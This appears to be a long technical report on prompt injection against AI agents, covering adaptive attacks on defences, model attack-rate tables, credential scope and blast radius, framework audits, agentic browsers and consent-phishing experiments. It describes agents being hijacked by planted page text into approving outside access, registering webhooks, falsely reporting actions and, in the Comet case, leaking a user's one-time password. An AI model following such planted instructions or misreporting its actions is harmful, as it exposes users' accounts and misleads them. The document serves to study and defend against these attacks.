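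Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and revises each attempt after seeing the result. The team automated this process in several ways and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences rely on prompting, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. On a standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

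StruQ, one of the 12, is about the nearest thing to a parameterised query for language models. It puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains the model to act only on the instructions. It did not prove robust either, which supports David C's view that training adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of the model without building one into it.

These are worst-case results. The attackers had ample computing power and, in most settings, plenty of feedback, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn whether the attack worked. The experiments also predate the models of 2026, and the team tested each defence separately, while a commercial product may combine several.

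A later comparison suggests that resistance to prompt injection varies widely between models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with planted text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high volumes of routine work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models.

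The models only attempted the action, because the tests ran in a sandbox that blocked any real effect. The averages also hide wide differences between models. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheaper models, attempted the action every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a flagship, never did, but both groups included models with high attempt rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no paired confidence interval for the difference between the groups, so the threefold gap is better read as a reason for caution about cheap models than as a measure of how much worse they are.

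Separate experiments in the same paper compared that wording with a crude demand for the same action. The rate of attempts rose from 0.027 with the crude demand to 0.459 with the subtler wording for Mistral Large, and from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7. However, a Latin American model tested in Spanish attempted the action less often with the subtler wording. The experiments used one author's collection of attacks and only single-turn exchanges, but they show how a model could look almost immune when tested only with clumsy attacks.

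The most encouraging figures come from system cards, in which developers report tests of their new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's result that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card's comparison with other companies' models. The technology news site VentureBeat covered the cards for two earlier Claude models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises independent tests that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026.

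| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Limited coding environment, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
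| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test in the system card, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General test in the system card, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% |

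Only rows from the same test are directly comparable, but they show progress. On one test, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% and Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0%. The low figures don't come only from developers' own tests, since Gray Swan found Anthropic's models close behind Google's. The safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model. In VentureBeat's figures, the rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser falls from almost a third to one in two hundred when Anthropic turns its safeguards on.

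An agent's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment but did badly with a graphical interface, so a single prompt-injection score is a poor guide to the security of a particular product. OpenAI's results also vary: TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives that newer model robustness scores of 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones, the kind faced by agents that read mail, though this is a trade site's second-hand account.

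Repeated attempts also help the attacker. According to the card that Schneier quotes, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.031)^15), but the measured figure was 20%. Attempts on the same scenario evidently tend to succeed or fail together, so some scenarios stay difficult however often the attacker tries, while others are easy.

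These figures don't refute the finding by Nasr and colleagues, because an attacker who keeps revising could try far more than 15 attacks. In a larger competition, which Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. The security vendor PromptArmor claims in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which had an attack success rate of only 2.5% in Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such results, but they agree with the competition's.

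The computer security writer Schneier concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. That fits the evidence, but whether such blocking is good enough depends on what the agent can do. Surapani and colleagues point out that a failure rate of a few per cent may be acceptable for text quality but not for irreversible actions, because attackers can try again. Attackers can also target many assistants. If the 2% rate carried over to real mailboxes, which no one has shown, an attacker who sent 15 well-made emails to each of 10,000 assistants would hijack about 200 of them.

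## How much can a hijacked agent reach during a session?

An attacker gains little from hijacking 200 assistants if each can only read a few invoices. The possible damage depends on the credential's reach, meaning the set of action-resource pairs it permits. Reading one particular message is one pair, and sending mail to one particular address is another. If a mailbox holds 20,000 messages, a token for reading and deleting mail has a reach of 40,000 pairs. Permission to send mail adds another pair for every email address in the world.

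A hijacked agent's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or send through it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the term as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach "before a new authorization ...". So if the user has to confirm each payment on a separate screen, payments fall outside the blast radius even though the token permits them. Telling the model in its prompt not to make payments doesn't put them outside the blast radius, because the agent can still make them.

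The blast radius can be smaller than the credential's reach, because an agent can use only the tools that its host program offers. For example, a token may permit deletion when the host program has no tool for deleting. It can also be larger than the credential's reach. Goel describes a development agent that runs in a sandbox but can start a deployment pipeline, an automated process that tests and releases software. The pipeline runs with credentials for the company's live systems. The agent never holds them, but it can write a script and have the pipeline run it.

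### More services and more agents

Each connected service adds to what a hijacked agent can reach, and the routes by which data can leak grow faster than the number of services. An assistant connected only to a mailbox has one route, reading mail and then sending it. If the user also connects a file store and a chat service, and the assistant can read from and send through all three, there are nine routes, because data from any of the three services can leave through any of them.

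An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that ordinary permissions miss this because the service evaluates each request separately. An agent can also combine sources to infer information that none of them contains. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that could infer somebody's relationships from their calendar, location, email and contacts.

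Some pairs of resources are much more dangerous to expose together than others. If one credential covers both a database and its backups, a hijacked agent can destroy the data and the means of recovering it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends putting authority over backups in a separate administrative domain, out of the agent's reach.

A main agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents. A sub-agent that receives a copy of the main agent's token adds no new pairs, but it adds another place where a stranger's text can influence how that token is used. If the sub-agent has its own credentials, the main agent's reach also includes whatever it can get the sub-agent to do.

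### Why duration matters when the scope stays the same

A mailbox token also covers messages that arrive after the user gives consent, so the data within its reach can change even if its scope stays the same for a year.

A long session also lets the assistant read text for one task while it holds permissions granted for another. The user may have allowed the assistant to send mail so that it could answer a supplier on Monday. When it reads a stranger's invoice for the summary on Thursday, it can still send mail. With separate credentials for each task, it would not have that permission while reading the invoices.

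Each additional document an agent reads is another chance for a hijack. Suppose an agent reads 60 documents in a session, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an injection that succeeds. The probability of at least one hijack is then 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

The 1% figure is deliberately simple and probably too high for an ordinary mailbox, where most messages contain no attack. Published rates measure how often an attack succeeds once the agent encounters it. Anthropic measured a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, and said that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports less than 0.08% in internal tests that combine attack techniques known to be effective.

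Duration matters even more at the lower rate. Suppose that one document in a hundred contains an attack and that 0.08% of attacks succeed. An agent that reads 60 documents a day then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being hijacked on any given day, but about a 16% chance over a year. These figures optimistically assume that attackers will keep using the techniques Anthropic tested. Even the perfect score that The Decoder reported for Opus 5 leaves some doubt. If an attack had a 1% chance of succeeding in each of the 129 browser scenarios, all of the attacks would still fail about 27% of the time.

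Assuming independence may overstate the risk, as it did for repeated attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate after a hundred would be over 99%. Messages from unrelated strangers are probably more independent than repeated attacks by one tester, though the same model reads them all.

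Stopping as soon as a task is done can keep an agent from reading planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports tests of short tasks in 20 scenarios, with the planted text at five different depths in the agent's run. Between the first and third positions, the odds of a successful attack fell roughly threefold for each turn of delay, mainly because many agents finished their task before they reached the text. An agent that goes straight on to another task, and reads more material for it, loses much of this protection.

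### One hijack under two kinds of credential

Suppose the 60 documents belong to six tasks with ten documents each, and only one task, replying to a supplier, requires sending mail. The table compares one credential for the whole session with a separate credential for each task, assuming the host program also clears the model's context between tasks. The mailbox again holds 20,000 messages, and all the figures are invented.

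| | One credential for the session | Separate credential for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hijack | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of a hijack while the agent can send mail | 45% | 10% |
| Messages a hijacked agent can read | 20,000 | 10 |
| Addresses it can write to | Any | The supplier's, during one task |

Separate credentials don't make a hijack less likely, because the model still reads the same 60 documents. But only the ten documents for the supplier task can now influence an agent that can send mail, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Even then, the attacker can only make the agent write to the supplier, which is useless for stealing data unless the attacker is the supplier or has access to its mailbox.

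This result depends on clearing the context. If the supplier task comes fourth and the model still has the earlier conversation, any of the 40 documents read so far could influence the reply, and the chance of a hijack while the agent can send mail rises from 10% to 33%. Long-term memory has the same effect across sessions. Surapani and colleagues describe how an agent can store planted text in one session and retrieve it as trusted context in a later one, when the agent may have different permissions.

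Developers can issue a credential for a single task in several ways, but each requires someone to work out in advance what the task needs. A user who asks for a summary of the invoices doesn't yet know which messages contain them, even if it's easy to specify afterwards that the task needed ten messages and one address.

### Misusing a token and stealing it

In the attacks described so far, the token stays in the host program and the attacker never possesses it. In a theft, the attacker obtains a copy and presents it from another computer, which is called replaying the token. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) treats the two as separate threats, and the remedies differ.

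An agent that protects its credential from theft may still misuse it. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes agents that refuse to reveal an API key but use it to complete an outsider's request. Similarly, an agent may refuse to give someone access to a processor but run that person's work on it. A test that checks only whether an agent leaks its key would miss both problems.

A hijacked agent can misuse a credential even if the company issued it correctly. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper about agents on supercomputers, assumes that the user legitimately started the agent, that the agent has the correct access and that the attacker has no administrator rights. The attacker can only influence what the agent reads or receives, for example by altering a simulation log, a README file or a message from another agent.

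If a thief copies a one-hour access token 20 minutes after it is issued, they have 40 minutes to use it, unless they also obtained the refresh token. A hijacked agent doesn't face this deadline, because its host program can renew the token. A short lifetime would limit misuse only if renewal required a new decision about whether the agent still needed access. An attack may also take only a few seconds, which is shorter than any practical token lifetime.

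Another protection against theft is to bind a token to the program that received it, so that the service also requires proof of that program's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi built a system that does this and found that a stolen token was useless unless the attacker could also present the victim's identity. But binding can't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own token, because the agent is the token's proper holder.

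| Measure | Effect on misuse through the agent | Effect on theft and replay |
|---|---|---|
| Short token lifetime | Little, if the agent can renew the token | Ends the thief's access when the token expires |
| Binding the token to one program | None | Blocks use from elsewhere |
| Removing a tool from the agent | Prevents that action | None |
| Narrower scope | Prevents actions outside the scope | Prevents actions outside the scope |

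The agent and the thief differ in the third row because the agent has to work through its tools, while a thief can contact the service directly and use everything the token permits. If the invoice assistant has no tool for deleting mail but its token allows deletion, only the thief can delete the mailbox.

An attacker can also use a hijacked agent to steal its credentials. In one of Goel's examples, a coding agent runs shell commands suggested in a README file, and the commands send the credentials in the agent's environment to an attacker's server. The attacker can then use the credentials even after the session ends, so somebody must revoke them.

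### Access that outlasts the task

The assistant may need a minute to summarise the invoices, but it can still access the mailbox afterwards. Surapani and colleagues use the term authorisation decay for a permission becoming stale because the task has ended, the user has changed the instructions or the material has become more sensitive. The token's expiry date doesn't reflect any of these changes. The researchers suggest that a service should also consider how long the task should last, when the user approved it and how many calls the agent has already made.

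Some companies leave access in place for agents that nobody uses. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, head of Token Security, discusses his company's finding that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it studied had never been used but still had live credentials. Token Security sells products that address this problem, so the figure needs independent confirmation. An unused chatbot reads nothing, so nobody can hijack it through a planted email. The more immediate danger is credential theft, particularly because 51% of the chatbots' external actions relied on keys written into their configuration instead of OAuth.

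Researchers have paid little attention to withdrawing access. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that retain information between tasks. Only 72 dealt with what authorises an agent to act on that information, and only 27 provided any way to roll back the effects. They found almost no work on retiring a token when the consent behind it has lapsed. They don't claim to have covered the whole field, but the imbalance persisted after 15 more rounds of searching aimed at governance and related subjects.

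Ding and colleagues also describe how an agent can use one approval twice. Suppose an agent crashes after making an approved payment, and its operator restores it from a copy saved before the payment. The agent may generate the request again in slightly different words. If the payment service treats this as a new request, it pays a second time under the same approval.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when someone terminates a supervising agent, the sub-agents it started can keep running without supervision. A user who closes the assistant's window may reasonably think the session is over while a sub-agent still has a working token.

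### What the logs record

A company can withdraw access quickly only if it notices the misuse. In the invoice case, the mail service's log contains a search, several reads and a sent message, all made with a valid token. If the agent uses the user's browser login, the log may not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. With OAuth, the log can identify the application, but it doesn't show whether the user or the stranger's email prompted the message.

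Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Even a person's name wouldn't establish who made the decision. The token used to forward the bank correspondence leads back to the user, who had nothing to do with it.

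Apelblat similarly points out that security teams' tools are good at detecting malware and suspicious logins, but a hijacked agent logs in normally and performs permitted actions, perhaps in an unusual order. To recognise the attack, an investigator would need the original request, the text the agent read and any messages between agents. The service's log contains none of these. The host program could record them, but somebody would have to link its records to the service's.

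### The finance sub-agent

Suppose a single credential covers both the mailbox and a payment account during the invoice assistant's session. The host program gives the assistant only tools for reading, so it can't pay anyone, although the credential would allow it to. But a finance sub-agent has a payment tool, and the host program passes it the same credential when the assistant asks for help.

The assistant passes the stranger's payment request to the sub-agent, which makes the payment, as in the chain that Surapani and colleagues describe. The sub-agent receives the amount, the account number and a valid credential, but not the user's request, which was only for a summary.

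The read-only limit existed only in the assistant's list of tools, not in the credential, so a sub-agent given the credential would not be bound by the limit. Sending the sub-agent a "read only" instruction would be better than nothing, but it would work only if the sub-agent obeyed it, and the stranger's text might lead the assistant to leave it out.

Apelblat gives a similar hypothetical example from customer support. A ticket asks for a password reset and includes an administrator's account number. The first agent copies the number from the ticket, and another agent, which is allowed to reset any customer's password, resets the administrator's. Each agent does its job correctly, but neither checks whether the sender has any right to the account. As with Hardy's compiler, the deputy uses its own permission to act on something the requester named.

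Muruaga proposes that software outside the model should calculate a narrower scope whenever one agent delegates to another. A scope is S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. The sub-agent receives the combination of the delegating agent's scope and the scope for its own role:

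S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent may do only what both scopes permit, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. If the assistant may read and the finance role may read and pay, the sub-agent may only read, so the fraudulent payment fails.

Muruaga proves that under this rule the blast radius cannot increase from one agent to the next. The proof also uses a risk budget, which gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 and limits the total an agent can use. Each sub-agent's total starts at the amount the agents before it have used, because otherwise an attacker could reset the budget by delegating again.

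The theorem doesn't guarantee a small blast radius. If the first agent and the finance role both have access to everything, their intersection is still everything. The rule also causes a problem when the user does want invoices paid. The assistant can delegate only authority it has, so it must be given authority to pay even though it has no payment tool. But it also reads mail from strangers, and once it has that authority, the rule would permit the fraudulent payment as well as the genuine ones.

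### 8,100 actions or 1.5

Dantuluri and Sundi measured the effect of narrowing credentials in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. They generated 2,000 random cases in which an agent delegated a task to a sub-agent and an attacker took control of the sub-agent. With a shared bearer token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every case. When a broker, a program between the agents and their tools, issued a token narrowed to the delegated task, the sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average.

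The result follows largely from the design. A sub-agent holding the shared token could reach everything because that token permitted everything. With the narrowed token, the broker checked each call and allowed only what the task needed. The experiment confirms that about 160 lines of Python worked as intended, but it used no language model, and nobody had to decide what a vague request required.

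The size of the difference also depends on the environment. If it had contained 16,200 actions, the shared token would have reached twice as many actions, while the narrowed token would still have reached about 1.5. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and emphasize the pattern more than the ratio. A narrowed token's reach depends on the task, while a shared token's reach grows with every service a company connects. This pattern would hold for any system that enforced the limits correctly.

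The count treats all actions as equal. A sub-agent limited to one action could still do serious harm if that action were a transfer from the company's main account, whereas access to 8,000 public documents might not matter. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmark for the severity of what a hijacked agent can reach.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles. They tested a separate, simpler program that they have not released, so other researchers would have to rebuild it to check the figures. They say they have not yet connected it to any of the frameworks they reviewed or tested it with a live model.

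### What do agent frameworks check by default?

The comparison is fair only if some developers give sub-agents a shared token with no outside check, so Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. About two months earlier, in June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic had published an audit of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents.

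| Software | Reviewer | Method | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Dantuluri and Sundi | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | Tool calls outside the task went ahead |
| CrewAI | Dantuluri and Sundi | Inspected the code | No built-in limit on delegated authority |
| AutoGen | Dantuluri and Sundi | Inspected the code | No built-in limit on delegated authority |
| Model Context Protocol | Dantuluri and Sundi | Read the specification | Some limits on tokens, but no narrowing between agents |
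| LangChain and LangGraph | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the source code and ran a LangChain demonstration | No authorisation of argument values |
| LlamaIndex | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the source code and ran a demonstration | No authorisation of argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Mellafe Zuvic | Read the public source code | No authorisation of argument values |

The Model Context Protocol did best in the first review. Its July 2026 rules restrict each token to one server, so a token stolen from one server won't work at another. The rules don't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Actual servers may also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live remote servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one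 authentication flaw in each.

Mellafe Zuvic asked more narrowly whether the software checks the values in a tool call before running it. All the audited software lets a developer choose which tools an agent can use. It may also check the form of the arguments, for example that an account number is a string. But a stranger's account number has the same form as a supplier's, and no default check determines whether the agent may pay that account. An agent with a payment tool can therefore pay any account that the tool and its credential allow.

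In the LangChain demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed tool call in place of a hijacked model's output. The call changed a merchant's payout account to one belonging to an attacker. LangChain ran it, and the simulated payment system recorded the new account. A similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex.

Stripe's toolkit limits the agent to a list of permitted actions, and a restricted API key limits it further. Within those limits, the public code passes on the amount, customer and currency that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may run further checks.

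Neither review found a conventional software bug. The frameworks leave authorisation to the developer, and Dantuluri and Sundi point out that none is presented as providing it. Developers can add human approval or a separate check of each call, so the reviews don't show how many finished products lack such controls. They do show that the frameworks don't check argument values by default, so a developer who connects a broad credential and accepts the defaults must rely on the limits of the credential and the service.

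## Why do web defences fail when an agent uses a signed-in browser?

When an agent works through the user's own browser, its credentials are session cookies, one for each site, and only the browser or the websites can check what it does. Both already run checks, because browsers were sending requests their users never intended long before AI agents existed. The usual defences work by establishing which site a request came from.

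### Cross-site request forgery

The best-known attack of this kind, cross-site request forgery, relies on browsers attaching cookies automatically. Suppose a user logs in to a bank and later opens a page that an attacker controls.

1. The browser still holds the bank's session cookie.
2. The attacker's page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank, with an amount and the attacker's account number already filled in. A script on the page submits it.
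3. The browser sends the request and attaches the bank's cookie, as it would for any request to the bank.
4. The bank receives the cookie, finds a valid session and makes the payment.

*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the standard that defines cookies, attributes the problem to cookies being a form of ambient authority. Cookies encourage websites to separate designation (in the web address) from authorisation (in the cookie), so the browser may supply the user's authorisation for something the attacker designated. The attack works without the attacker ever learning what the cookie contains. Hardy diagnosed the same problem in a compiler, and Barth lists "confused deputy" as another name for the attack.

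Barth suggests that websites consider putting a secret in a resource's address, so that anyone who names the resource must also know the secret. Such an address would work as a capability, though Barth warns that the approach would not solve every problem.

### How websites check where a request came from

A page's origin is its scheme (such as https), host name and port. Under the same-origin policy, browsers stop a script on one origin from reading pages on another. The script can still send requests there, so the policy doesn't prevent forgery by itself, but it makes anti-forgery tokens possible. A bank puts an unpredictable value, the token, into its payment form and refuses any payment that arrives without it. An attacker's page can send a payment request but can't read the form to find the token.

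A website can also use a setting called SameSite to tell the browser when to withhold a cookie. The IETF's *Cookies* (2025), the successor to Barth's document, sets out the rules. The IESG (2025), the steering group for internet standards, approved it in December 2025. With the Strict setting, the browser leaves the cookie out of any request that another site caused. With Lax, it still includes the cookie when the user follows a link from another site and the request only fetches a page, but a hidden payment form on that site would be sent without it. *Cookies* describes Strict as a robust defence but advises developers to keep using anti-forgery tokens too.

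Strict cookies inconvenience ordinary users. Someone who follows a link from webmail to a private project page will seem to be logged out, because the request came from a different site. The document suggests that sites use two cookies, one for reading and a Strict one for making changes, and ask the user to log in again if the Strict one is missing.

Clickjacking gets round the token by using the bank's real form. The attacker loads the bank's page in an invisible frame and places it over a harmless-looking button. When the user tries to click that button, the click lands on the bank's button instead. The form contains the correct token because the bank produced it. Websites therefore tell browsers not to display their pages inside other sites' frames. SameSite cookies also help, because the browser treats a page framed by an unrelated site as cross-site.

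### The agent submits the genuine form

An attacker who can hijack an agent can plant text on one site that leads the agent to open another site in the normal way, fill in its form and press its button. The attacker therefore doesn't need to forge a request or disguise a page.

| Defence | What it prevents | What happens with a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | A script on one site reading another site's pages | The agent reads both sites itself and carries text between them |
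| Anti-forgery token | A request from outside the service's own form | The agent loads that form, so its request includes the right token |
| SameSite cookie | Another site using the user's login | The form is on the service's own site, so the browser attaches the cookie |
| Framing restriction | Another site displaying the page inside its own | The agent opens the page directly, without a frame |

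A Strict cookie might briefly hinder the attack. If the agent follows a link from the attacker's page, the service will at first treat the agent as logged out. But the browser treats a request that no page caused, such as one for an address typed into the address bar, as coming from the same site, so an agent that opened the address directly would probably be logged in.

Like other capabilities, Barth's secret addresses would do little better, because the attacker can describe the page and leave the agent to find the link.

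Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. In four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet), the agent could act on web pages and read material that a page had embedded from another origin. They conclude that an attacker with a working prompt injection could use any of the four to take actions on another site. The same-origin policy's protection is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

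The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not type into pages even when the user asked them to. This made them safer but much less useful. Claude for Chrome was the riskiest in one respect, because it could run its own JavaScript inside any page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each agent to do what a page instructed, rather than trying to develop sophisticated injections. This is an easier test for an attacker than a real injection. Atlas complied, and the other three refused. The researchers also used Atlas to copy content between origins, in both directions. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete injection attack. That is a fair description of the study's limits, since it shows what the browsers allow a hijacked agent to do but not how often an attacker could hijack one.

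### An agent that approves a stranger's access

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often agents complete one kind of unauthorised action, which gives an attacker lasting access to the user's account. People can already fall for a version of this called consent phishing, in which the attacker registers an application with an OAuth provider and lures them to the provider's genuine consent screen, hoping they will approve the application's access. An agent in a signed-in browser can give that approval for the user.

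In the first of two scenarios, the user asks an agent to read an update about a billing export and summarise the next steps for a support team. A two-sentence note on the page describes an access review as holding up the export, and links to it. The review is a consent screen on a different origin, where an outside application is requesting access to the user's billing workspace, although the user's task involves only reading.

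The second scenario involves a webhook, through which a service sends an account's events to a chosen web address as they occur. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in an integration guide. A note in the guide contains an instruction to register an outside address. The user has delegated the setup but has not decided where the billing data should go.

Both notes describe the action as a routine part of the work, without telling the agent to disregard its task. Mellafe Zuvic found similar, subtler wording more effective than crude demands.

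Hossen tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in agents built on browser-use, an open-source framework that gives the model a text version of each page and carries out the model's clicks and typing. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When Hossen replaced the notes with harmless text, none of 92 runs produced a request.

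In the 72 harmless consent runs, Hossen also removed the link to the access review, so the agent had no obvious way to reach it. The 20 harmless webhook runs give a cleaner comparison because Hossen kept the link to the settings page. The agents still registered no webhooks.

The consent screen did not deter the agents. It showed the requested permission as a code containing the word "privileged", and in ten of the runs it also included a request to review the details before approving. However, it had only an approve button, while a real consent screen normally has a way to refuse.

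The attack succeeded in all 73 runs, but those runs repeated just two notes, one for each scenario. It succeeded less often with other combinations of model and wording. On an alternative version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved the request in four of ten runs. With a less direct note in small print, Haiku approved it in four of ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Hossen did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which resisted attacks better in browser tests and might also resist these notes better.

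The effects of both actions would outlast the agent's session. An approved application receives its own access, and a registered webhook keeps delivering events until someone removes it. The attacker therefore needs to hijack the agent only once, and closing the browser afterwards doesn't undo either action. Hossen's server only recorded each approval or registration, and didn't issue a real token or send any data.

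### Telling the agent the rule

Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded after Hossen added an instruction against them to Haiku's prompt. The instruction said that page text was untrusted, that only the user's task could authorise a change in access, and that the agent should refuse unrelated requests for approval. The instruction also blocked one of ten approvals that the user had requested.

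The same instruction appeared to work far better on the alternative, labelled version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. That version named the parties' roles in its web addresses, marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and used the phrase "OAuth consent", which echoed the instruction's wording. We can't tell which of these differences helped the model. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 35% to 93% for the neutral pages and 0.3% to 45% for the labelled ones. An attacker has no reason to label planted text as untrusted, so the result on the neutral pages is the better guide to real attacks. A developer who tested only the labelled pages would have thought the instruction nearly solved the problem.

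### Comparing the request with the user's task

Hossen's alternative, the authority envelope gate, adds a check at the service and leaves the model and its prompt unchanged. The envelope is the set of approvals or webhook registrations that the user's task authorises. Each approval entry specifies the application, account and scope, and each webhook entry specifies the destination address.

1. Before the agent opens any page, software fixes the envelope and gives it to the service.
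2. The agent carries out its task as usual.
3. When a request for an approval or registration arrives, the service compares its details with the envelope and rejects anything that isn't there.

A request for a summary has an empty envelope, so the service rejects every approval. The webhook task also has an empty envelope because the user didn't name an address.

In all 70 attack runs with the gate, the agent sent the unauthorised request. Some agents tried again, and the service rejected all 103 requests. The agents were as thoroughly hijacked as before, but the attacks had no effect on the account.

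A gate that rejected everything would have done just as well in those runs, so Hossen included 73 control runs in which the user's task named the action. The action went through in every one. In a harder test, the near-miss, the task authorised the right application for an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Haiku submitted the request for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. If the envelope had named only the application, the gate would have let Haiku's requests through, so its protection depends on how much detail the envelope contains.

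The gate rejects even a legitimate webhook address if it comes from the guide, so the user must repeat the task with the address included. Hossen accepts this because it prevents page text from choosing the destination, but did not measure how often it would annoy people. The gate also requires the scope in the agent's request to match the one in the service's record, but doesn't check it against the user's task. Since an application chooses which scope to request, a real envelope would have to specify the scope as well.

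Hossen ran all the sites on a local server that treated every request as coming from a signed-in user. The server had no login, so the experiment did not test SameSite cookies. The server also did not require a password or other confirmation at the moment of approval. Some real services do, and that might have stopped the agents.

Hossen also supplied the correct envelopes, by writing them in advance or using software that recognised the wording of the test tasks. The gate's perfect record therefore shows that the comparison works once the service has a correct record of what the user authorised. A real service would also need a way to tell when an agent was operating the browser, and a way to receive the envelope that page text couldn't alter. A company running agents on its own applications could arrange this fairly easily, but an outside website would need new ways to exchange information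 with the agent's maker.

Blocking the request did not remove the planted instruction from the agent's report to the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who trusted the summary might then approve the access themselves on the consent screen. In two other runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had approved the access. Hossen recommends that the service notify users of a rejection directly, and that developers treat the agent's summary as possibly influenced by an attacker.

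### The Comet disclosure

Researchers had already demonstrated a similar attack on a product that people were using. Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In July 2025 they found that Comet passed web page text to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration that began with a comment on the discussion site Reddit, where they had hidden instructions behind a spoiler tag. The user did nothing more than ask Comet to summarise the page. The agent then:

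1. opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address;
2. started a new login to Perplexity with that address, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time password;
3. opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the password;
4. posted the email address and password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

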